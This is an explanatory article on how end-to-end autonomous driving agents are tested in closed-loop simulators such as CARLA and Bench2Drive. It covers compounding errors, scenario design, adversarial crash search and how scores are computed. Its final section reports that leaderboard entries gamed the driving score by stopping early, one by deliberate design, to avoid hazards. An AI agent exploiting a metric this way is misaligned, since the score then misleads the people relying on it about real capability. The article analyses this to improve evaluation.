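# Evaluating rare safety failures of end-to-end autonomous driving agents in closed-loop benchmarks

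## End-to-end driving agents and closed-loop testing

An end-to-end driving agent is a single learned system that turns sensor data, such as camera images and the car's speed, into driving decisions. Researchers test these agents mostly in simulation because staging near-collisions on real roads is dangerous and expensive. In a closed-loop test, the agent's actions change what its sensors receive next, as they would on a road. Closed-loop benchmarks are fixed sets of such test drives, many of them built around dangerous situations that are rare in ordinary traffic. They report average scores, and an agent can score well on average while still hitting the same kind of obstacle nearly every time it meets one.

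### From sensors to steering

The older design for a self-driving car uses separate modules to detect objects, predict where they will move, plan a path, and control the steering and pedals. Engineers can inspect each module, but errors pass from one to the next. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) adds that such a system is hard to optimise as a whole. An end-to-end agent replaces it with one differentiable model, so an error measured at the output can adjust every parameter back to the sensor input. The model can still have separate parts for perception, prediction and planning. In UniAD, a widely used agent, these parts exchange learned features and train towards the final plan. End-to-end agents are harder to inspect than modular systems, however. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes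 agents that map images straight to actions as largely black boxes, fragile in situations that are underrepresented in their training data.

The inputs vary by agent and by the rules of the test. The CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition, allows up to eight cameras, two LiDAR units (laser scanners that measure distance) and four radars, plus satellite positioning, a motion sensor and a speedometer. The agent also receives a route, which CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* specify as a sparse list of points, sometimes hundreds of metres apart, each with a command such as "turn left at the intersection".

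Some agents output steering, throttle and brake directly. Most instead output a trajectory, which is a short series of waypoints, or positions the car should reach over the next few seconds. According to *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026), developers prefer trajectories because they are less noisy training targets than wheel and pedal movements. Testing an agent that outputs trajectories therefore requires other software to turn the waypoints into steering.

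### Learning from a privileged expert

Most of these agents learn by imitation. The training software records sensor data and a teacher's actions as the teacher drives, and the agent learns to produce the same action from the same data. Human teachers are costly in a simulator, so developers use a privileged expert, a driving program that reads the simulator's true state and doesn't need to recognise anything in an image. Researchers call this method "Learning by Cheating".

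PDM-Lite, a common expert, searches the map's lane network for a path, shifts that path around static obstacles, and brakes when it forecasts a collision from the exact position and motion of every nearby road user. The student isn't given this information and must rely on cameras and perhaps LiDAR. If the expert brakes for a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van, the student is trained to brake even though the pedestrian doesn't appear in its sensor data.

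In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) measured how much this mismatch hurts the student's driving. They restricted the expert to hazards that the student's sensors could register, made it drive more cautiously in poor visibility, and retrained the same student on the new demonstrations. The student's driving score, a 0-to-100 measure that combines progress with penalties, rose from 22.5 to 34.1 on a benchmark with long routes, though only from 83.6 to 84.9 on one with short routes. The expert drove no better than before, but its demonstrations were easier to copy.

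Privileged experts also provide an upper reference for learned agents. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) built routes with unfamiliar hazards and ran an expert on them to check that they were passable. The expert succeeded on 95.3 percent, so if a learned agent fails on most of those routes, impassable routes can't explain most of its failures.

### One cycle in the simulator

CARLA is an open driving simulator built on a game engine, and most closed-loop research on end-to-end agents uses it. A test in CARLA consists of routes, each with a fixed start, path and destination. Along each route, the benchmark stages one or more scenarios, which are prepared traffic situations such as a pedestrian stepping out, a parked car's door opening, or roadworks blocking the lane. An infraction is an event that the benchmark penalises, such as hitting another vehicle or running a red light.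 The evaluation harness is the software that runs the test and computes the scores.

During a route, the same cycle repeats:

1. The simulator renders what each sensor would register from the car's current position.
2. The harness hands these data to the agent, together with the navigation signal.
3. The agent computes a plan, typically a set of waypoints.
4. A controller converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake. Bench2Drive, a benchmark that Jia, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Bench2Drive*, built on CARLA, uses a PID controller, a standard feedback rule that corrects according to the current error, its running total and its rate of change. To steer, it aims at a point about four metres ahead on the agent's planned path.
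5. The simulator applies these controls for one time step, moves the car according to its physics, and moves everyone else. Other drivers may brake because the agent has just pulled out in front of them.

CARLA runs at 20 steps per second in these tests, so each step covers 0.05 seconds and a 30-second route takes 600 steps. If the agent replans at every step, the car follows only the first 0.05 seconds of each plan.

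In CARLA's synchronous mode, described in *release 0.9.4* (2019), the simulator waits for a command from the client program before continuing, so traffic stands still while the agent computes. An agent that needs half a second to compute each plan therefore reacts as quickly in simulated time as one that needs a hundredth of a second, and failures caused by slow computation never appear.

### How errors compound

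Take a lane 3.5 metres wide and a car 1.8 metres wide. Centred, the car has 85 centimetres to spare on each side. Suppose the agent's steering is slightly off, so that each step leaves the car 2 centimetres further right than the expert would have put it. What happens next depends on how the agent responds to being off-centre. If $d_t$ is the offset in centimetres after step $t$, a crude model is

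$$d_{t+1} = (1+k)\,d_t + 2, \qquad d_0 = 0,$$

where $k$ describes that response.

- With $k=-0.05$ the agent takes back 5 percent of its offset at every step. The offset levels off at 40 centimetres and the car stays in its lane.
- With $k=0$ the agent does not react to the offset at all. The car crosses the lane marking after 43 steps, a little over two seconds.
- With $k=0.05$ the view from off-centre confuses the agent, and it errs more the further out it gets. The car crosses after 24 steps, or 1.2 seconds.

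An open-loop test would give all three agents the same score. It takes recorded sensor data frame by frame and compares the agent's plan with what the recorded driver did. Every frame comes from the recorded position, so $d$ is always zero and $k$ has no effect. All three agents therefore miss by 2 centimetres on every frame.

Imitation training does little to constrain $k$ either, for the same reason. The expert rarely leaves the middle of the lane, so the training data contain few examples of returning to it. This is a form of distribution shift, in which the agent's own mistakes lead it into situations that its training did not cover.

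Standard learning theory assumes that each test example is drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that imitation breaks this assumption because later observations depend on earlier actions. An earlier result by Ross and Bagnell, restated in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020), shows that if an agent picks the wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ at each of $H$ steps, its total loss relative to the expert can grow as $\epsilon H^2$, up to a ceiling of $H$.

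Errors grow with roughly the square of the drive's length because the agent never recovers from a mistake. If an agent errs once in a thousand steps and is lost from then on, it spends an average of about 19 steps lost in a 10-second drive (200 steps) and about 71 in a 20-second drive, nearly four times as many. An open-loop test of the same agent would count an average of 0.2 wrong actions in the shorter drive and 0.4 in the longer one.

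Steering is continuous, which can make compounding errors worse. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that in some problems with continuous actions, the error grows exponentially with the number of steps, as in the $k=0.05$ case, and that longer demonstrations do not help. These are worst cases, and real agents often recover. Still, Nguyen and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap between their best student and its expert to compounding errors and failed recoveries. On Bench2Drive, the student finished 86.8 percent of routes without an infraction, and the expert finished 96.6 percent.

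### What an open-loop test can and cannot measure

Open-loop tests remain popular because they require few resources, need no simulator, and can use real footage. They measure how closely the agent's plan matches a competent driver's when the car is already where that driver would have put it.

That condition makes some agents look better than they are. In nuScenes, a widely used collection of real recordings, about three quarters of the frames only require the car to continue straight. Many open-loop tests also supply the recorded car's speed and motion, which reveal a lot about what the driver does next. *Driving on Memory* (2026) tested agents without cameras. On one benchmark that offers both kinds of test, they trailed an agent with cameras by substantially more in the closed loop, where the recorded motion is available only for the first planning step. *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark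 for highway work zones, notes that an open-loop test also cannot reveal an agent that stays safe by barely moving, because the recording fixes how far the car gets.

Jia and colleagues tested the same agents in both open loop and closed loop. The larger version of UniAD had the smallest open-loop error, an average of 0.73 metres from the recorded path, but completed only 9.5 percent of the closed-loop routes successfully. DriveAdapter had a larger error of 1.01 metres and completed 30.7 percent. The comparison does not isolate the effect of design, because DriveAdapter also learned from the expert's internal features during training, but it shows that the open-loop ranking did not predict the closed-loop ranking. Jia and colleagues consider open-loop error useful for checking whether training has converged, and for little else. In *BridgeSim*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that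 the agreement between open-loop and closed-loop scores weakens as the simulated drive gets longer, as one would expect if errors compound.

Some tests fall between the two. NAVSIM takes one plan from the agent and simulates it for four seconds without letting the agent revise it, while other road users follow their recorded paths. HUGSIM reconstructs recorded streets in 3D, so it can render what the car's cameras would show even when the car leaves the recorded path.

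### Two kinds of rare failure

Here, a rare safety failure means a collision or dangerous traffic violation that would occur infrequently per kilometre of ordinary driving. Most benchmarks deduct points when an agent waits too long behind a parked truck, but that delay is not a safety failure under this definition.

Such a failure can be rare because the situation that causes it is rare. For example, an agent that has never learned to stop and wait may crash every time hay bales completely block the road. Its record on ordinary roads would still look perfect, because hay bales almost never appear there. Nguyen and colleagues mention a Waymo dataset of real driving that oversamples events making up less than 0.03 percent of daily driving.

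A failure can also be rare because the agent only occasionally makes a mistake in an everyday situation. For example, it might respond correctly to a red light 9,999 times out of 10,000.

For a given type of situation, an agent's failures per kilometre equal the exposure rate (how often the situation occurs per kilometre) multiplied by the probability that the agent fails in it. A situation that arises once in 10,000 kilometres and always leads to a crash therefore causes as many crashes as one that arises every kilometre and leads to a crash once in 10,000 occurrences.

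A benchmark has to test for rare-situation failures and occasional errors differently. Staging a rare situation, such as the one with hay bales, two or three times is enough to expose the failure, but the benchmark's designers must first think to include it. Finding occasional errors doesn't require anticipating unusual situations, but it does require repeating each scenario many times. Bench2Drive stages each of its 44 scenario types on five routes, so an agent that fails 1 percent of the time in one type will pass all five of its routes about 95 percent of the time.

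Random failures are sometimes hard to distinguish from failures caused by rare situations. An agent that misses one pedestrian in a hundred may be missing every pedestrian in dark clothing on a wet night. Its failures would then seem random only because nobody has identified the situation that causes them, and the agent would keep failing in that situation.

### The benchmarks

The benchmarks differ in where their scenes come from and how far the agent has to drive. Most use the CARLA simulator, including *HiDrive* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which is built on a newer version with more realistic rendering. NAVSIM, HUGSIM and the collision-avoidance test NeuroNCAP start from real recordings.

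| Benchmark | Simulator or data source | Route length | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA Leaderboard 2.1 | CARLA | about 9–12 km | 2025 |
| Bench2Drive | CARLA | about 150 m | 2024 |
| Longest6 v2 | CARLA | 1–2 km | 2025 |
| Fail2Drive | CARLA | 219 m on average | 2026 |
| HiDrive | CARLA (Unreal Engine 5 version) | about 150 m | 2026 |
| NAVSIM | nuPlan recordings | 4 seconds | 2024 |
| HUGSIM | nuScenes, Waymo, KITTI-360 and PandaSet recordings | up to about a minute | 2024 |
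| NeuroNCAP | nuScenes recordings | one staged near-collision | 2024 |

Route length strongly affects driving scores. In a comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, HiP-AD, a camera-only agent, scores 86.8 on Bench2Drive but 7 on Longest6 v2, which has longer routes. Part of the drop comes from the scoring, because penalties accumulate along a route, and part from HiP-AD's training on data suited to Bench2Drive. But longer routes also give small errors more time to grow and contain more hazards. *CLEAR* (2026), a study that trains driving agents by trial and error in simulation, counts 5 to 21 scenarios on each Longest6 v2 route, compared with one on each Bench2Drive route.

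## How rare and dangerous situations are built into test routes

Dangerous situations are too rare on ordinary roads for a test to rely on meeting them by chance. *SafeBench* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2022) cites a rate of roughly one per 30,000 miles, based on California's reports on self-driving test cars. Bench2Drive's 220 routes total only about 33 kilometres, yet 190 of them contain a hazard or a conflict with other traffic. The other 30 test basic skills such as turning at a green light. Designers chose which situations to include, where to place them and when to trigger them, and each choice affects how a failure should be interpreted.

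### Where the situations come from

The CARLA Leaderboard bases its scenarios on a typology that Najm, Smith and Yanagisawa (2007), in *Pre-Crash Scenario Typology for Crash Avoidance Research*, compiled for NHTSA, the US road safety agency. They sorted an estimated 5.9 million police-reported crashes from 2004 into 37 types, based on what the vehicles were doing and what went wrong just before impact. Running into a stopped vehicle was the most common type, at 16.4 percent of crashes. Hitting a pedestrian while driving straight on made up only 0.66 percent. Among single-vehicle crashes, these pedestrian crashes were 2.2 percent of the total but caused 12.6 percent of the "functional years lost", a measure of life and ability lost to injury.

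CARLA's *Traffic Scenarios* lists 21 types of scenario, including a car that runs a red light and a pedestrian who emerges from behind a parked vehicle. The Leaderboard software divides them more finely. *DriveLM* (2023) reports 38 scenarios in version 2.0 of the software, while Jia and colleagues report 39 and added five of their own to make the 44 in Bench2Drive.

A typology built from human crashes leaves out situations that people handle so easily that they hardly ever crash in them, even if a learned agent would fail in them every time. Crash counts also combine how often a situation occurs with how often drivers fail in it, so they don't give an exposure rate. This complicates converting benchmark failures into failures per mile.

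### From a crash type to a staged event

In CARLA, a route file contains the route's waypoints, weather, and scenarios with their parameters. A scenario begins with a trigger. OpenSCENARIO, a standard format for describing scenarios from the industry body ASAM, defines an event as something that starts when a condition becomes true and then sets off actions. A typical condition is distance. *Neural Network Guided Evolutionary Fuzzing for Finding Traffic Violations of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) gives each pedestrian a trigger distance, a target speed and a distance to walk. Once the car comes closer than the trigger distance, the pedestrian walks the set distance at the target speed and then stops.

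A test scenario scripts the behaviour of every road user except the agent. For example, *Towards an Ontology for Scenario Definition for the Assessment of Automated Vehicles* (2020) specifies a pedestrian crossing test in which the car starts at 8 metres per second and has to reach a point 80 metres ahead, but leaves the car's actions open. If the pedestrian set off at a fixed time, a slow agent would arrive after the pedestrian had crossed. Starting the pedestrian when the car comes within a set distance reduces this problem, but a car that drives very slowly from that point will still arrive too late.

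The end condition depends on the scenario. In CARLA's *List of Supported Scenarios*, a car-following test ends when the agent stops close enough behind the other car or time runs out. Another test ends after the agent has driven a certain distance. Bench2Drive deducts points if the agent does not finish certain scenarios within four minutes.

### A pedestrian behind a parked car

Suppose the agent drives at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) past a parked car, with 1 metre between the two. A pedestrian walks out from behind the parked car at 1.5 metres per second, the walking speed in *VLADriveBench* (2026), a set of CARLA tests for agents that write out their reasoning. The distance that the agent needs to stop is

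$$d = v\,t_R + \frac{v^2}{2a},$$

where $v$ is its speed, $t_R$ its reaction time and $a$ its braking deceleration. *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (2023), which calculates safe speeds past parked vehicles, assumes a reaction time of 1 second. It notes that recognising and tracking a new road user may take 0.4 seconds or less, but that the brakes also need time to respond. With assumed decelerations of 8 m/s² on a dry road and 5 m/s² on a wet one, the stopping distances are:

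| Speed | Reaction time | Dry road | Wet road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 0.4 s | 7.7 m | 10.3 m |
| 30 km/h | 1.0 s | 12.7 m | 15.3 m |
| 50 km/h | 0.4 s | 17.6 m | 24.8 m |
| 50 km/h | 1.0 s | 25.9 m | 33.2 m |

Suppose the pedestrian comes into view when the car is 20 metres away on a dry road. With a 1-second reaction time, the car reaches the pedestrian's line after 1.5 seconds, still travelling at 35 km/h. By then the pedestrian has walked 2.3 metres. The car is 1.8 metres wide and covers the strip from 1.0 to 2.8 metres out, so it hits the pedestrian however hard it brakes. With a reaction time of 0.4 seconds, it stops about 2 metres short. If it had been driving at 30 km/h, it would have stopped 7 metres short even with the slower reaction.

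Small changes to the trigger distance matter just as much. With the trigger at 23 metres, the braking car arrives just as the pedestrian leaves its path, while at 4 metres the car has passed before the pedestrian reaches its path. At some distances in between, the agent cannot avoid contact by braking, so only a slower or more alert agent can pass the test.

The agent could slow down before anyone appears, but unlike a privileged expert, it would have to treat every parked car as a possible hiding place. In the 2023 calculation, the safe speed drops below 1 metre per second for a short stretch, and few human drivers slow down that much. Whether the 20-metre version is a fair test therefore depends on how much caution one expects from a good driver who cannot see behind the car.

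### Long routes and short routes

Each Leaderboard route contains many scenarios. Jia and colleagues report that the official routes are 7 to 10 kilometres long. The route files described in CARLA's *Get started with Leaderboard 2.1* average 8.7 kilometres for the 90 training routes, 12.4 for the 20 validation routes and 10.3 for the 20 test routes. CARLA keeps the routes for the online competition secret.

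Long routes resemble real trips more closely than short ones. An agent that leaves a construction site badly positioned has to face the next hazard from there, which a test with one hazard per route would never show. But long routes make failures hard to attribute. The harness stops a route if the agent strays more than 30 metres from its path or does nothing for 180 seconds, so the agent never meets the remaining scenarios. If an agent has a 3 percent chance of ending the route at each of 20 scenarios, it reaches the last one in only 56 percent of runs. Later scenarios therefore get fewer trials, and an average over whole routes mixes scenarios the agent failed with scenarios it never reached.

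Jia and colleagues moved away from long routes for two reasons. First, the scores no longer separated the agents, because every method on the Leaderboard at the time scored below 10 out of 100. The scores also varied widely from run to run because penalties multiplied along a route. Three runs that each covered 90 percent of a route and ran zero, one and two red lights would score 90, 63 and 44. Second, they wanted results for separate skills, which an average over long routes can't provide. In March 2025, CARLA changed how it combines penalties but kept the routes and scenarios. This weakens the first objection but not the second.

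Bench2Drive instead gives each scenario a short route of its own. If an agent fails all five routes with a pedestrian behind a parked car and passes everything else, it clearly has trouble with that scenario, though the reason may be unclear. The five routes of each type differ in town and weather, so an agent that fails only the foggy one may have trouble with pedestrians, with fog, or with the two together. An agent without a rear-facing sensor can't detect an ambulance approaching from behind, so it will fail to give way regardless of what it has learned about giving way. The "Give Way" ability score covers only that scenario type and one other, so it is based on just ten routes.

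Short routes have another, less discussed drawback. When almost every route contains a hazard, an agent that brakes for anything unusual looks skilled. Bench2Drive's basic routes and its penalty for driving too slowly work against this, but they don't pair each hazard with a harmless version of the same scene. *VLADriveBench* does this for crossing pedestrians by adjusting trigger distances and sideways positions so that the pedestrian is in the car's path in two scenarios and has already cleared it in two others. An agent that passes only the first two has learned to stop for pedestrians without judging where they will be.

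### What Bench2Drive agents train on

Bench2Drive also comes with an official training set, so that differences between agents reflect their design more than their data. It contains 2 million frames, recorded at ten per second, in 10,000 clips that average about 20 seconds. A privileged expert called Think2Drive drove the routes, and Jia and colleagues kept only clips without infractions. They trained their own comparison agents on the base version, which has 1,000 clips.

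The training clips cover the same 44 scenario types as the test, spread as evenly as possible. A Bench2Drive score therefore measures how an agent handles familiar kinds of hazard in new places, while Fail2Drive and HiDrive add unfamiliar kinds. Although the clips are balanced by scenario type, Jia and colleagues point out that only a few frames in each clip show the interaction itself. An agent could match the expert closely on nearly all frames and still fail to brake in the half-second when it should. This is one way an agent can have a low average error in training yet crash the same way on every route of one type. The filter for clean clips also removes recoveries from serious mistakes, which are already scarce in expert driving.

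### Searching for crashes

Hand-set parameters cover only a tiny part of what could happen. One scenario in the 2021 fuzzing study, with a leading vehicle and a pedestrian, has 26 adjustable parameters. Trying ten values of each would take $10^{26}$ runs. Adversarial generation searches this space for settings in which the agent crashes. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026), which uses such scenarios for training, states the aim in a form that amounts to

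$$\phi^* = \arg\max_{\phi \,\in\, \Omega} \; P(\text{collision} \mid \pi, \phi),$$

where $\pi$ is the agent, $\phi$ describes how another road user moves, and $\Omega$ is the set of movements that leave the agent a way out. Early generators often searched without the restriction to $\Omega$.

SafeBench brought four generators together in CARLA and applied them to eight crash types from the NHTSA typology, with ten routes for each type. One of them, AdvSim, works as follows:

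1. It takes the existing path of a nearby vehicle and expresses it through a kinematic bicycle model, a simple formula that turns acceleration and steering into a path that a car can follow.
2. The simulator runs the agent against that vehicle and records the outcome.
3. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to all the settings tried so far and their outcomes.
4. The search picks the next setting where this model predicts a bad outcome for the agent, or where the prediction is still very uncertain.
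5. The cycle repeats until the budget runs out, and the most dangerous setting becomes the test scenario.

The search needs no access to the agent's internals. *KING* (2022) searches more directly, using a model of vehicle motion to compute how each small change in another vehicle's path would affect the danger. It caused collisions more often than black-box search, with less computation. It also found that imitation-trained agents coped poorly with minor changes in other vehicles' behaviour, even though the agents received an exact map of their surroundings. Adding the generated scenarios to the training data made the agents considerably better at avoiding collisions.

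The generators in SafeBench produced 3,140 scenarios, and Xu and colleagues kept the 2,352 in which at least two of four test agents crashed. The agent with the best score on ordinary routes, 0.833 on a scale up to 1, had the worst score on these, 0.497. This suggests that scores on ordinary routes are a poor guide to performance in dangerous situations, but the evidence is weaker because the scenarios were selected using crashes by the same four agents that were then tested on them. Each agent received only its distance to the next waypoint, its speed, its rate of turn and a signal for a vehicle in front, so a scenario in which two of them crashed may be easy for an agent with cameras. The filter would also keep any scenario in which no driver could avoid a crash, because all four agents would crash in it.

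Newer generators control the search more tightly. In *CCFM* (2026), one vehicle tries to hit the agent in a specified way, such as from the side, while the others react to traffic normally. Every vehicle replans at each step, so the attacker can respond if the agent tries to evade it. In *CARLA-GS* (2026), which renders its scenes from real recordings, a language model picks the attacking vehicle and the side it should strike from. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) treats the choice of generator and the method for judging the outcome as linked problems. A generator that searches only for collisions will miss an agent that runs red lights at empty junctions.

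### Unrealistic and unavoidable crashes

An optimiser rewarded for crashes will find the easiest ones, which often involve another driver doing something absurd. *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors* (2024) classified the collisions from an unrestricted generator and found vehicles that rammed the tested car from behind at extreme speed, struck it at right angles, or hit it rear to rear. When the study limited the attacking vehicle to manoeuvres resembling recorded human driving, all the remaining collisions were of natural types. This made the scenarios more realistic, but they challenged the tested car less often.

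*Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (2021) searches for scenarios within patterns learned from recorded traffic, which makes it hard to produce behaviour that is realistic but very unlikely under those patterns, such as a parked car pulling out. Bench2Drive includes that situation as a hand-written scenario. A model of normal traffic is least reliable for the rare behaviour that a safety test needs, so hand-written scenarios remain useful alongside generated ones.

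A realistic crash can still be unavoidable, so the usual check is to have an expert attempt the scenario, as with Fail2Drive's routes. *From Attacks to Curricula* resets the simulator, repeats each generated attack with a privileged expert driving, and uses the result to decide whether the scenario is solvable. CARLA provides simpler evidence for the Leaderboard's new scenarios, in the form of a recorded manual drive through each one that scored 100 percent. These drives show that each scenario type can be solved in at least one place, but not that every version on every route can be.

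The expert's success doesn't show that the agent could have passed, because the expert may have information that the agent's sensors can't register. The expert in *From Attacks to Curricula* knows the future positions of the other vehicles. The 2021 study has the same weakness, and its solutions sometimes evade an attack before there is any sign of one. In one case the car doesn't enter the roundabout where the crash would have happened. In the pedestrian example, an expert with that knowledge would slow to 30 km/h in time and pass, and a camera agent at 50 km/h would then fail a scenario marked as solvable. A fairer check would restrict the expert to what the agent's sensors can register, as Nguyen and colleagues did for training. A solvable scenario may also be marked unsolvable if the expert drives poorly and fails where a better driver would pass.

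*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) instead selects scenarios by who would be to blame. It picks attackers that can create an avoidable conflict from their current positions, then searches for crashes that a reference model of a competent driver would have prevented. The study held the tested system responsible for most of the crashes it found, and this held under two other standards of good driving. This seems a better criterion than solvability alone, because it compares the agent with a reasonable driver rather than an all-knowing one. However, the reference model is itself open to dispute, since it needs an assumed reaction time, as the stopping-distance formula does.

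Scripted actors can also be unrealistic. *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model for autonomous vehicle control* (2026) compared CARLA's standard pedestrian with a model of human crossing behaviour. The standard pedestrian mostly walked in a straight line, paid little attention to the approaching car, and often still crossed when the car was only 6 seconds away. An agent can hit such a pedestrian where a real person would have waited. *HABIT* (2025) has more varied pedestrians, who stand at the kerb, gesture or look around before they cross, so an agent has to tell who is about to step out.

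### Situations and rules that no scenario covers

The CARLA Leaderboard's list of scenarios is narrower than its source. Animal crashes made up about 5.5 percent of the crashes that Najm and colleagues counted, nearly six times the share of pedestrian crashes, but the list has no animal scenario. It also has no scenario for a car that reverses into another (2.2 percent) or drifts out of its lane into a car travelling the same way (1.65 percent).

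Some road users in the scenarios break rules, but only in a few fixed ways, such as cars running red lights and groups of pedestrians crossing against the signal. An agent can learn these violations without learning to expect others, such as a driver coming the wrong way down a one-way street. Similarly, the only obstacles that block the lane are construction sites, accidents and parked vehicles, and an agent that recognises these three may not have learned to stop for solid objects in general. *Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Driving* (Song, Lin and colleagues, 2026) derives thirty representative critical scenarios from existing accident datasets and benchmarks, and still judges standardised benchmarks insufficient.

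The harness also has to check the rule that a staged situation is meant to test. Bench2Drive's published penalties cover collisions, red lights, driving too slowly, failing to yield to emergency vehicles and running out of time in a scenario. They don't cover speeding, following too closely or leaving a cyclist too little room. In the pedestrian example, an agent that passes at 50 km/h with 10 centimetres to spare receives the same score as one that slows down and waits.

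## How the driving score is calculated

The driving score rewards an agent for the distance it covers and marks it down for infractions. For each route, the harness multiplies the route completion (the percentage of the route's distance that the agent drove) by the infraction penalty, a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with every infraction. The score is the average of these products over all $N$ routes, with a maximum of 100:

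$$DS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i\,P_i$$

Two formulas for the penalty $P_i$ are current. In the older one, which CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* sets out, each infraction multiplies the penalty by a fixed factor:

$$P_i = \prod_j p_j^{\,n_{ij}}$$

Here $n_{ij}$ is the number of infractions of type $j$ on route $i$, and $p_j$ is the factor for that type. Bench2Drive still works this way. *Learning Agent-Centric Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a paper from November 2026, defines the Bench2Drive score with multiplied penalties. The CARLA Leaderboard itself switched in March 2025 to version 2.1, which adds up coefficients $c_j$ and divides:

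$$P_i = \frac{1}{1+\sum_j c_j\,n_{ij}}$$

A low factor is harsh in the older version, while a high coefficient is harsh in the newer one.

| Infraction | Factor in 2.0 | Coefficient in 2.1 | Penalty after one infraction in 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Collision with a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Collision with a static object | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
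| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Not yielding to an emergency vehicle | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Exceeding a scenario's time limit | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

Both versions of the Leaderboard also penalise driving too slowly, which Bench2Drive usually leaves out of the driving score.

### One route by hand

Suppose an agent on a 10-kilometre route hits another car in the second kilometre and runs a red light in the fifth. After 6 kilometres it strays more than 30 metres from its path, and the harness ends the route. Straying has no penalty factor of its own, but ending the route early limits route completion to 60%. The older formula gives 60 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 25.2 points, and the newer one gives 60 / (1 + 0.70 + 0.40) = 28.6. The order of the collision and the red light doesn't affect either score.

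The sample result file in CARLA's documentation lists the wrong penalty and score. It describes an agent that ran a red light and left its path after 25.4 percent of the route, and gives a penalty of 0.8 and a score of 20.32. In version 2.0, a red light should give a penalty of 0.70 and a score of 17.8. The documentation for version 2.1 includes the same file, although the score there should be 18.1. Readers who check a correct calculation against the sample may therefore think they have made a mistake.

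Off-road driving has no fixed coefficient. Instead, the harness lowers the penalty multiplier by the share of the route that the agent drove off-road, so that stretch earns roughly no credit. An agent that drives 5 percent of a route on the pavement loses about as much as one that stops with 5 percent of the route left, provided it hits nobody there.

The overall driving score is the average of the route scores, each of which is the route's completion percentage multiplied by its penalty. Suppose an agent finishes one route with a penalty of 0.5 and covers 20 percent of another without an infraction. Its route scores are 50 and 20, so its driving score is 35. Multiplying the average completion (60 percent) by the average penalty (0.75) would instead give 45. This gap can be large on long routes, because an agent often collects the most infractions on the routes where it gets furthest.

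### Why stopping early paid off

In the older formula, each factor applies to the whole distance driven, including the part before the infraction. Running a red light in the tenth kilometre removes 30 percent of the score earned in the first nine. Suppose a 10-kilometre route has red lights at 2.5, 5 and 7.5 kilometres, and an agent runs each one it reaches. It scores 100 × 0.7³ = 34.3 if it finishes the route, but 75 × 0.7² = 36.8 if it stops just before the third light.

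The general case needs one assumption, which is that infractions come at a steady rate. Let $I$ be the factor by which an average kilometre multiplies the penalty, $L$ the length of the route in kilometres, and $x$ the fraction of it that the agent drives. Then

$$S(x) = 100\,x\,I^{Lx}, \qquad S'(x) = 100\,I^{Lx}\,(1 + xL\ln I).$$

The derivative is zero at

$$x^* = -\frac{1}{L\ln I}.$$

An agent that runs one stop sign per kilometre has $I = 0.8$. On a 10-kilometre route, it would score 16.5 points by stopping at its best point, $x^* = 0.45$, but 10.7 by finishing the route.

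The best stopping distance, $Lx^* = -1/\ln I$, is about 4.5 kilometres for this agent, whatever the route length. The penalty at that distance is $1/e$, or about 0.37, so stopping raises the score whenever the agent expects a penalty below 0.37 for the full route. Running roughly three red lights produces a penalty that low. On Bench2Drive's 150-metre routes, an agent would have to run nearly 19 red lights per kilometre before stopping helped. *SimLingo* (2025), which presents a driving agent built on a language model, likewise finds that the trade-off arises only on long routes.

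Stopping also incurs little penalty under the other rules. The 180-second limit on inaction usually ends the route before the four-minute limit on a blocked scenario can apply. The speed check happens only when the agent completes a quarter of the route, so an agent that parks before then is never checked.

### What stopping did to real scores

In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) derived the same curve for their agent TransFuser++, which came second among the sensor-based entries in the 2024 CARLA challenge. On a 10.295-kilometre route, stopping early raises the driving score if $I$ is below 0.907. They estimated $I = 0.43$ for their agent, so the best stopping point was 11.5 percent of the way along the route, or 1.18 kilometres. Because both inputs were estimates, they set the agent's target speed to zero after 1.5 kilometres.

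They then ran the agent with and without early stopping on CARLA's 20 validation routes. Without early stopping, it completed 68.5 percent of the distance and scored 0.96. With early stopping, it completed 11.5 percent and scored 5.10. Early stopping also raised the score of a version trained without data from the test town, from 1.08 to 3.73. The agent's driving had not improved, but stopping early meant it no longer met most of the hazards on the route.

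The steady-rate model predicts the direction of this effect but greatly overestimates its size. With $I = 0.43$ on a validation route of average length (12.4 kilometres), it gives a score of about 3.5 points at 11.5 percent completion and 0.05 at 68.5 percent. The real agent's score fell by a factor of five when it drove further, while the model predicts a factor of 65. The model applies the same rate to every kilometre, so it ignores differences between routes. A few routes that go well or end early can raise an average that is otherwise close to zero.

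None of the good entries on the Leaderboard's secret test routes completed more than 18.1 percent of the distance. Zimmerlin and colleagues conclude that all of them stopped early, "either explicitly or implicitly". An agent that gets stuck after a kilometre benefits in the same way as one that parks on purpose. Average penalties for the five entries they list lie between 0.31 and 0.50, around the 0.37 that the model predicts for the best stopping point. The single-digit scores from that period are therefore weak evidence of how these agents would have driven a full route.

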